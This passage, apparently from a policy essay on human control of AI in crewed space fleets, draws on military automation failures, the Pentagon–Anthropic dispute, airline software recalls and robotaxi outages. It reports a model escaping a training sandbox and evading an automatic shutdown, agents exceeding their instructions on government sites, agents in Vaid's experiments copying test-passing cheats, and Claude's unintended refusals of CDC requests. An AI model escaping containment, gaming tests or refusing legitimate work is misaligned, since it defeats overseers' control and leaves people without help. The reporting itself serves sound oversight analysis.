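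John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, worked with the Patriot missile system for more than 35 years. In CNAS's *Patriot Wars*, he writes that he is less optimistic than he was about using such systems safely. He adds that the job left to the operators is hard to prepare for and to do. They may watch a screen for weeks and then have to recognise the software's one mistake in under a minute.

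The crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes made almost the opposite mistake on July 3, 1988. While fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. Aegis correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing and sending a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. One of them also linked it with a military code that probably came from another aircraft.

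The captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The large screens in front of him did not show the aircraft's height, so he depended on what people called out. Navy investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort the data without realising it.

*Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, examines both cases as examples of how hard it is for people to work with such machines. Telling crews to trust the computer less might have saved the Tornado but would have been useless on the Vincennes. In each case, checking one decisive fact would have helped more. On the Vincennes, that fact was whether the aircraft was climbing, which a second person could have checked by reading its height aloud from the display. A spacecraft commander about to shut down an AI for steering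 towards a station should likewise get the distance and closing speed from someone looking at the numbers.

### The battle short

Much of a warship's equipment shuts down automatically to prevent damage. A generator, for example, may cut out when it overheats. In battle the shutdown can be more dangerous than the damage, because a ship without power may be unable to steer, fight fires or defend itself. Some equipment therefore has a setting called a battle short, which bypasses the shutdown. The term comes from the practice of short-circuiting fuses before combat so that they could not blow.

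The commander has to choose this setting before knowing whether anything will go wrong. Over the next hour, let *p* be the chance of a real fault and *f* the chance of a false shutdown. Let *h* be the chance of losing the ship if the generator runs on through a real fault, and *l* the chance of losing it if the power fails. Bypassing the protection is safer when

*p* · *h* < (*p* + *f*) · *l*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that *p* = 0.01, *f* = 0.02, *h* = 0.5 and, in battle, *l* = 0.2. The risk is 0.5% with the battle short on and 0.6% with it off. The commander should switch it on, even though running through a real fault is more dangerous than losing power, because false shutdowns are twice as common as real ones. In quiet waters, *l* might be 0.01. The risk with the battle short off would then fall to 0.03%, and the commander should leave it off.

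A spacecraft could have a switch, like the one Challenger's crew used, that stops an automatic monitor from shutting down the AI during an operation such as a landing. The AI must not be able to turn on this override, which should expire after a few minutes. The comparison is imperfect because engineers can estimate *h* from experience for an overheated generator, but would have to guess it for a malfunctioning AI.

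### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025, governs autonomous weapons through Directive 3000.09. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to any weapon that can select and attack targets by itself once someone activates it, including one that an operator supervises and can override.

The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons says they must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not require a person to approve every shot, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although people often read it that way. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic objects in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* that neither the original directive nor the new one makes clear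 what level is appropriate. Some flexibility is unavoidable, since nobody could approve each shot against a dozen missiles arriving together. But it also lets the department judge its own compliance against a standard it has not defined.

The rules on stopping a weapon are more concrete. The department's principles for AI call for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior." Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If a weapon cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask for further instructions. A ship's AI could follow the same rule when an engine burn or repair takes longer than planned.

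Senior officials have to approve most fully autonomous weapons twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree before formal development. Before the weapon enters service, approval is needed again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms requires a new review. This rule would suit a fleet because it would prevent a supplier from using an old approval for a heavily retrained AI.

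Supervised weapons that defend crewed ships are exempt from the senior review if they target equipment, such as incoming missiles, rather than people. The exemption covers attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Aegis appears to qualify in its usual defensive role. In cases of "urgent military need", the Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review if one of four top officials asks. The general requirement for human judgement still applies under a waiver.

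The review's practical effect is hard to judge. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or the department had waived it.

Testing and training once had to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended. Since the 2023 revision, they have only had to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do, as Paul Scharre of CNAS (2023) noted. The new wording better reflects what testing can achieve, but it also makes approval easier. No later version appears to have come out by early December 2026. In January, a monograph from the US Army War College (2026) urged the department to include a framework centred on people in its next update.

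The directive's exclusions include unarmed vehicles and autonomous systems that are not weapons. It would therefore mostly not apply to an AI that ran the air, power and steering of a military spacecraft, even if it covered the guns on the same ship. ARI argues for settling human oversight before the government awards a contract, because the design largely fixes it after that. The same is true of a crew's controls, as the dispute over the Starship lander shows.

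### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The larger policy change came on January 9, 2026, when Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". *When the Court Said Orwellian*, a forum post about the dispute that followed, quotes a passage from the same strategy as the order, which held that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

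US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked it to drop all its restrictions on use. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which barred Claude from lethal autonomous warfare and from mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records these facts as undisputed in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

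On February 24, Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. He threatened to declare it a supply-chain risk if it refused, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile because the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

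Amodei refused, and more than an hour before the deadline President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that depended on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal decision in March was narrower and concerned defence contracts.

The Pentagon's main argument was about reliability in battle. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also objected to a proposal he said Anthropic had made in December 2025, which would have required the military to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He cited an executive who had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei had since confirmed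 that the company had no objection.

Supporters of the Pentagon saw the dispute as a question of democratic authority. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company could decline the government's business, but could not embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations."

Anthropic replied that it knew its models' weaknesses. It did not think Claude was reliable enough to choose human targets, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and it thought surveillance law had not kept up with what AI could do. Amodei said that military decisions belonged to the department and offered to help it change suppliers. In court, the company's lawyer argued that the government could choose not to buy Claude if it did not meet their needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court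 Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

The Pentagon was right that a commander cannot stop to ask a supplier for permission in the middle of a fight, and Anthropic was right that a supplier may know about failures that a customer has not yet seen. If the Pentagon had only declined to buy Claude directly, Claude would have remained in products that other contractors sold to the military. But the Pentagon could have dealt with that through its contracts for those products, without barring the contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic.

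### How two courts reached different answers

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. Judge Rita Lin in California decided one on August 27, and the federal appeals court in Washington decided the other in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026).

| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
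| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was there a risk? | No articulable basis to think Anthropic would sabotage its model | Ample support, because Claude had refused tasks and might not perform as needed |
| Free speech | Officials unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Fair process | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
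| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld, two judges to one |

The difference in wording explains part of the conflict, because it is easier to call a domestic company "any person" than an "adversary". The Pentagon told the appeals court that the two designations were separate actions, so losing the case over one did not undo the other, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

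But the judges also differed about which facts mattered. Lin emphasised that Anthropic could do nothing to Claude after delivery. She also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation to say that the two sides were "very close". The D.C. Circuit emphasised that Anthropic had trained Claude, before delivery, to refuse certain requests.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects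 the full court to take the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The request was still pending in November.

### What a supplier controls after launch

The court records distinguish three powers a supplier might have over an AI: controlling it remotely, limiting its use by contract, and training it to refuse some tasks.

Anthropic could not remotely alter or shut down the models it had supplied to the Pentagon, and it could not see the Pentagon's prompts. To change Claude's behaviour, it would have had to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would have tested before using. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing the two disputed limits, so if the Pentagon had broken them, it could only have complained or sued.

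Training was different because its effects stayed in the model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. The refusals appear to have been unintended, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. A similar refusal on a spacecraft could be fatal. If a crew asked which chemicals might be producing a poisonous gas, an AI trained to avoid helping with chemical weapons might refuse to answer, and a message to the supplier could take 20 minutes to arrive.

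An agency buying an AI for a crewed fleet should therefore ask for a frozen version that nobody outside the fleet can alter in flight, and a full account of what its developers trained it to refuse. Test crews should then ask it emergency questions until they find refusals that the supplier did not expect. If the supplier wants to forbid some uses, both sides should agree on the exceptions before launch, because a limit that requires a call to the supplier would be useless in most of the emergencies described so far.

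The supplier should still be able to say that its AI is not fit for a job. If an agency punished a company for saying so, the next company might keep quiet. That would repeat on a larger scale what happened to some of the engineers who had doubts about Starliner.

### When a government withdraws an AI

Politicians can also take an AI away from people who want to keep it. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, which regulate what may go to foreign countries and people, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on July 1. An executive order in June had called for a voluntary system in which the government would see top models before release, and had stated that it did not require licensing. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, described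 the result as licensing in practice.

The withdrawal lasted 19 days. Most office workers could use another model for that long, but a ship between planets could do so only if it carried a second system able to run everything for weeks. Export controls could also divide a fleet if a government barred foreign partners from using an AI that its own crews still used.

The reason for such an order would matter a great deal to a crew. If officials had discovered a dangerous flaw, the commander might need to restrict the AI that day. If they were worried about a foreign rival obtaining it, shutting it down in flight would add danger and achieve nothing. Secrecy could prevent the crew from learning the reason. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing AI.

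Agencies obeyed Trump's February order quickly. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and NASA ended at least some of its access around the same time. On March 2, three days after the order, the Department of Health and Human Services was telling staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. On a spacecraft, that work has to be done before the AI is cut off. By April, according to news reports cited in the same ruling, NASA had begun using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, about two months after it cut back its access to the company's AI. Nothing in the court's account indicates that engineers had found or fixed a fault in that time.

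### What the United States and China have agreed

Ships from rival countries may one day operate close together, and each government would want to know whether a person or an AI controlled the other's ships. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have begun to talk about this but have written down very little. President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026.

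| Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| AI should stay "always under human control" | China's account of the talks |
| Some "joint guardrails" are needed | Trump's remarks, without details |
| People must always be involved in military decisions made with AI | Remarks by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent; in no written statement released after the talks |

Catherine Thorbecke reported the first two statements in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Voice of America reported the third in November. Axios reported that, after an earlier summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

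Bessent's version would be the most significant if both governments confirmed it, but it is the weakest evidence of an agreement because neither side put it in writing. A narrower commitment from 2024, that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, has a firmer basis because it appears in the White House's written account of a meeting between President Biden and Xi.

Even a signed promise to keep people "involved" could mean several things. An officer who switches on an Aegis doctrine statement an hour before an attack is involved in the launch, and so is one who approves each missile. To reassure the crew of a nearby ship, a government would have to be more specific. It could promise that no AI will bring its ships within 10 kilometres of another country's without a named officer's approval. The other crew could check much of that by watching the ships' paths.

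The incident channel may be more useful than the general statements. If a Chinese ship suddenly turned towards an American one, a message that its AI had failed could keep the Americans from treating the turn as an attack. In space, such a message would help only if it reached the other crew before they had to react.

### Which decisions belong to politicians

The case for political control is strongest where an AI could start a war or endanger people who never agreed to the risk. For example, an AI that steered towards a foreign ship might provoke an armed response. Elected leaders can answer to the public for such a risk in a way that a flight director or a company cannot. Companies have their own interests, and voters cannot remove their executives. Under the civil chains of command, a government is also responsible for the ships it registers.

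Judges tend to accept this reasoning in wartime. In April 2026, the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the designation of Anthropic. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

The same dispute shows that political control can be slow and can lack technical expertise. The appeals court took 200 days to rule after Anthropic sued, and a crew might have reached Mars in that time. Hegseth's three-day ultimatum was faster, but it left little time to find out who depended on Claude. The Pentagon made its written case in a four-page memo, and the government later backed away from the memo's central technical claim that Anthropic could reach into deployed models.

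Political interest may be the hardest problem to correct. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance". The D.C. Circuit disagreed, so the motive remains contested. But a crew should not have to wonder whether an order to shut down their AI reflects a danger on the ship or a political dispute in Washington. Political pressure can also keep an unsafe system in use, as people feared with Starliner.

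Better communications could tempt leaders to interfere more. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* warns that automation may encourage senior leaders to bypass their staff and the commanders below them. A minister who could see a ship's live data might want to give orders about its AI directly. On the ground, only the flight director should be able to pass such an order to the crew.

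A workable division would have politicians make the decisions that depend on public values, while people who can see the ship's condition make the decisions that depend on it.

| Decision | Who should make it |
|---|---|
| Whether an AI may control weapons, or approach another country's ships | Elected leaders, before launch and in public where possible |
| How much risk to crews and the public is acceptable | Elected leaders, with advice from engineers and the crews |
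| Whether to stop buying from a supplier | The government, with reasons that a court can review |
| Whether to remove an AI from a ship in flight | The government may order it, but the flight director and commander choose when |
| Whether to shut down an AI in an emergency | The commander |

The fourth decision is the most likely to cause conflict, because a government that distrusts an AI will not want to wait. The order should therefore include a deadline, and if the ship cannot meet it safely, the flight director should have to explain why in writing. Meanwhile, the crew could restrict the AI.

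An AI may have only seconds to dodge an approaching object that could be debris, a broken satellite or a weapon, and the manoeuvre itself could alarm another country. *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027*, an opinion piece in The Space Review, argues that current US space doctrine does not settle who has authority over such manoeuvres. It wrongly blames the signal delay to high orbits for making human approval too slow. A signal takes only about a quarter of a second to reach geosynchronous orbit and return, but getting approval from several levels of command takes far longer, and an enemy could jam the link.

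The article proposes that the Space Force define thresholds beyond which a spacecraft may act alone, and that each craft keep a tamper-proof record for commanders to examine once contact returns. The thresholds would work like Aegis doctrine statements and could go wrong in the same way if a commander left them active in the wrong place. The people aboard a crewed ship should know the thresholds, because the AI might begin a violent manoeuvre without warning.

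## Restricting or halting the AI on every ship at once

If every ship in a fleet runs the same AI and one copy goes wrong, the other crews can either keep trusting theirs or all switch to their backups on the same day, when the specialists who could help them are busiest.

### Ten separate faults or one shared flaw

Suppose ten ships fly for a month, and each has a 1% chance of a dangerous AI fault in that time. (The figures in this section's examples are invented.) The average number of ships with a fault is the same whether the faults are independent or shared, but the worst case, a fault on all ten ships, is far more likely if they are shared.

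| | Independent faults | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of ships affected | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one is affected | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that two or more are affected | 0.4% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten are affected | 1 in 100 billion billion | 1 in 100 |

When faults are independent, a crew in trouble can almost always get help from another ship. A flaw shared by every ship causes trouble less often, but when it does, no ship can help the others.

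Real fleets fall in between, because some faults, such as a worn sensor or a mistake on one ship, affect only that ship. But a few shared faults largely determine the worst case. If only a tenth of each ship's risk came from a shared flaw, the chance of all ten ships failing together would still be about 1 in 1,000.

A fault in one ship's AI is also evidence that the AIs on the other ships are faulty. On the same assumption, the chance that any given sister ship has a faulty AI rises from 1% to about 11% once the first AI fails. That is just above the 9.5% threshold at which the crew in the earlier example should have shut down their AI.

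But that example concerned a single ship. If the nine sister ships kept the AI, the fleet would lose an average of 0.20 ships, compared with 0.18 if all nine switched to backups with a 2% risk of loss each. If that risk rose to 3% because nine crews needed the same experts at once, the average loss would be 0.27, and halting the AI on every ship would be more dangerous than leaving it running despite the suspected fault. The backups might also share a flaw.

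### The A320 action of November 2025

Airlines and regulators have already had to withdraw flight-control software from thousands of aircraft in a single weekend. On October 30, 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancun to Newark, pitched nose down without a command and descended for several seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family*. The aircraft diverted to Tampa with 15 reported injuries, the law firm Clyde & Co wrote in *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025).

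The suspected cause was the elevator aileron computer, which controls the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. The rest of the fleet kept flying for four weeks while Airbus analysed the event. On Friday, November 28, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and asked airlines to take immediate precautions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made the precautions mandatory the same day. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued its own order to American operators. EASA later traced the weakness to a software update.

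EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) barred affected aircraft from flying passengers after 23:59 UTC on Saturday, November 29, until airlines had replaced or modified the computer. An unmodified aircraft could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where engineers could do the work. EASA skipped its full consultation process because of the urgency.

According to Clyde & Co, the action covered about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family in service. ch-aviation reported that engineers could undo the recent update on newer aircraft between flights, in a few hours at most, but older aircraft needed different hardware. Wizz Air had finished by Saturday morning, and IndiGo had nearly finished work on its roughly 200 affected aircraft. Avianca had more disruption and stopped selling tickets until December 8. Most operations were returning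 to normal by Monday, December 1.

American Airlines first said that about 340 of its aircraft were affected, then reduced the number to 209 after Airbus clarified which ones needed work. A space fleet could avoid this confusion by keeping an up-to-date list of the software and hardware on every ship. Without one, crews might shut down a sound AI or leave a faulty one running.

Airbus diagnosed the problem and recommended a fix, regulators made the fix mandatory, and airlines carried it out. The FAA acted after EASA notified it of the danger under a bilateral agreement. Governments with ships in the same fleet could make a similar agreement, each promising to adopt safety orders from the regulator that certified the AI.

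Regulators could reasonably act on weak evidence because a mistaken order would have done little harm, while the danger in the worst case was a movement violent enough to exceed the aircraft's structural strength. EASA cited one incident and a preliminary assessment that the computer was a "possible contributing factor". FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 of the 2,007 US aircraft it covered might need the change, which would take three hours of labour and cost $255 per aircraft, not counting parts.

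EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order in July, after a two-week public consultation in April. It kept the original requirement but defined the affected computers more clearly. It also let airlines install other approved units, including later ones, not just the earlier version named in November, and required them to update the flight manuals of affected aircraft. A fleet could follow the same sequence, issuing a short, blunt order first and a more precise one after engineers and operators had commented.

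Airliners land every few hours, so engineers could soon work on each one on the ground. A ship on its way to Mars has nowhere to stop, so its backup would have to keep the crew alive while they loaded the earlier software. Ships travelling together might also share the same flaw, and a solar storm could trigger it in all of them at about the same time, so their crews would not have four weeks to study the first failure.

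### When every vehicle asks for help

Making an AI wait for a person's confirmation is a mild restriction on one ship, but it works across a fleet only if enough people are available to answer. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals and mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request a person's confirmation before proceeding.

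Waymo, quoted by Stanford CIS, a technology law centre, said its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. But so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

A backlog like this can build up quickly. Suppose one specialist supports ten ships, each AI asks one question an hour, and an answer takes five minutes. The specialist has 50 minutes of work an hour and can just keep up. If a shared fault makes each AI ask three questions an hour, 150 minutes of work arrive every hour. After two hours, the specialist is three hours behind.

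Because of the delays, at least three Waymo vehicles directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires. At a city hearing, Waymo apologised and said the surge had also delayed its answers on the hotline for emergency crews.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that driverless cars generally stop and ask for help when they are unsure what to do. He called the incident an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed. Stopping is usually safe for one taxi, but many stopped taxis can block a city's streets. Some taxis in the incident blocked one another, and Stanford CIS thought this would be hard to resolve if the company treated each car as independent. Similarly, ten ships each holding a safe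 position near a station might block the docking port that one of them urgently needed.

Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reported. The company said its confirmation process dated from its early deployment and no longer suited the size of its fleet, Reuters reported in *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025). Waymo began giving the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed "more decisively".

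This remedy gives the software more freedom just when conditions are unusual. That may be reasonable at a junction, where the cars had already managed thousands of crossings, but a ship's AI might have no such record with the emergency it faces. Mission control could instead answer a common question once for the whole fleet, such as by telling every AI to ignore a certain sensor. This would clear the backlog, but a wrong answer would also reach every ship.

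Koopman and Missy Cummings, another expert, told Reuters that robotaxi operators should need additional permits once their fleets exceed a certain size. A regulator could likewise require a space fleet to pass a drill in which all ships call for help at the same time, and to repeat the drill whenever the fleet grows.

### Stopping a fleet from outside

California halted another robotaxi fleet, run by Cruise, after a single crash. On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which struck and trapped the pedestrian. On October 24, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate without safety drivers, effective immediately and with no end date.

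The department said in *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. KQED reported that the company had failed to disclose full details of the collision. Cruise disputed this and said it had shared the material promptly.

California restricted Cruise's software but let the company keep its permit for testing with a safety driver. Cruise then stopped its driverless service across the United States. Stopping safely was fairly easy, because a taxi can park and its passengers can travel some other way. The case also shows how much a regulator may depend on the operator for evidence. A space fleet could reduce that dependence by sending each AI's records directly to the regulator as well as to the company.

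In September 2026, OpenAI had trouble stopping an AI on its own computers. A research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in the filter for internet address look-ups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

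Later that month, OpenAI paused training of its latest models. Hours earlier, on September 25, it had disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had acted beyond their instructions on US government websites. The company said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

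OpenAI now has a central system for tracking and stopping the models that run on its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It is designed to keep working when other systems fail, and if it goes down itself, the models' output stops too.

That last feature makes sense in a laboratory, where an unnecessary stop mainly wastes time and money. On a crewed fleet it could be disastrous, because a broken radio link or a fault in one control room would shut down the AI on every ship. A ship that loses contact should keep its current controller running within limits set before launch, and leave any shutdown to the commander or an onboard monitor. The drawback is that people on Earth could not stop a faulty AI while the link was down.

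### How cheating spreads between AI agents

Different ships' AIs might also pick up bad behaviour from one another, even if they run different software. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents based on six leading models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and required agents to report any task they could not complete. Agents cheated by writing such code to pass the faulty test.

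When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw them still cheated.

Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that nobody had labelled as accepted, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

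The experiments are strong evidence that seeing a cheat caused more cheating, because Vaid changed what agents saw while keeping the task the same. They are weaker evidence of how often this would happen on ships, because every task was a programming problem, most of the agents used one model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. One of the models tested, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. When agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all of them followed the rule.

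One ship's AI might find that marking a sensor as "under repair" silences an alarm. If an automatic check on the ground accepted the entry, AIs on other ships could read it in a shared log and do the same. Giving the ships different AIs would not reliably prevent this.

The crews could cut the messages between the AIs while leaving each one in control of its own ship. They would lose useful warnings and repair methods from the other ships, but no crew would have to fly on a backup. Mission control could also have a new repair method tested independently or checked by a person before the shared log marks it as accepted.

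### Rolling back in stages

A fleet that wants to return to earlier software can try it on one ship first. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the old version no longer works with equipment installed since, and would endanger any ship that loaded it. If all ten ships in a fleet load it together, the change endangers an average of 0.5 ships. If one ship loads it first, and a day's trial is enough to reveal any problem, the average falls to 0.05.

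Meanwhile, the other nine ships spend another day with the suspect AI. If *d* is the chance that it endangers a given ship during that day, a trial is safer when

0.05 + 9*d* < 0.5,

or when *d* is below 5%. At 1% a day, the average number of ships in danger is 0.14 with a trial, compared with 0.5 without one. At 10% a day, it is 0.95 with a trial, and the fleet should change every ship at once.

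The A320 action fits this reasoning. Airlines had recently flown with the earlier software and could install it on the ground, so waiting for a trial would have gained them little. A space fleet would do best to try the old version first on a ship docked at a station, where the crew could leave if the software failed. A ship about to land should normally go last.

### Keeping one ship on different software

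A fleet can also prepare for a shared flaw by running a different AI on one ship. Suppose nine of ten ships run the same AI, which has a flaw with a 1% chance of appearing in a given month. The tenth ship's AI is less well tested, so it has a separate 3% chance of failing that month. The chance of all ten failing together is then about 1 in 3,300, compared with 1 in 100 if they all ran the same AI.

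The average number of failures rises from 0.10 to 0.12, and the crew of the tenth ship bears all the extra risk. That crew should know this before they agree to fly. The fleet also has to pay for a second set of engineers, tests and training.

The protection is weaker if the two AIs learned from similar data. If the tenth ship's AI failed in a fifth of the cases where the others did, the chance of losing all ten to AI faults would be about 1 in 500. It is cheaper to leave one ship a version behind, but that protects only against flaws introduced in the latest update. Some airlines had this kind of protection in November 2025, whether or not they had planned it. Turkish Airlines, for example, told ch-aviation that only 8 of its 177 A320-family aircraft were affected.

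The different ship would also have to be close enough to help and have room for more people. A capsule with two spare seats could not evacuate nine crews, although its AI could still help them check their own instruments. Planners could place the different ship near the middle of the fleet and give it extra air, power and docking equipment, but it would then carry less cargo.

### Letting a ship refuse a central halt

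A central order to halt the AI could reach ships in different situations. Suppose two of the ten ships are landing and eight are cruising. Keeping the suspect AI gives every ship a 3% risk of loss. Switching to the backup carries a 10% risk during a landing but only 0.5% while cruising.

| Response to the order | Average number of ships lost |
|---|---|
| Every ship keeps the AI | 0.30 |
| Every ship halts it | 0.24 |
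| The landing ships refuse and the others halt it | 0.10 |

Letting commanders refuse an order to restrict or halt the AI is valuable when they know something that the people issuing the order do not. It also protects the fleet if an attacker or a mistaken official sends a false order, since one message could otherwise disable the AI on every ship.

However, some commanders will refuse when they should obey, perhaps because a faulty AI has persuaded them that it is sound. In this example, each cruising ship that wrongly refuses adds 0.025 to the average loss. The right to refuse still makes the fleet safer unless six or more of the eight cruising ships wrongly refuse.

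Flight rules could reduce wrongful refusals by letting a commander refuse the order only in named situations, such as a landing or a failed backup, and only until the situation ends. The commander should have to tell the fleet which situation applies and confirm it with instruments that bypass the AI. A ship that keeps using a suspect AI can endanger nearby ships, so they should move out of its way if its commander refuses.
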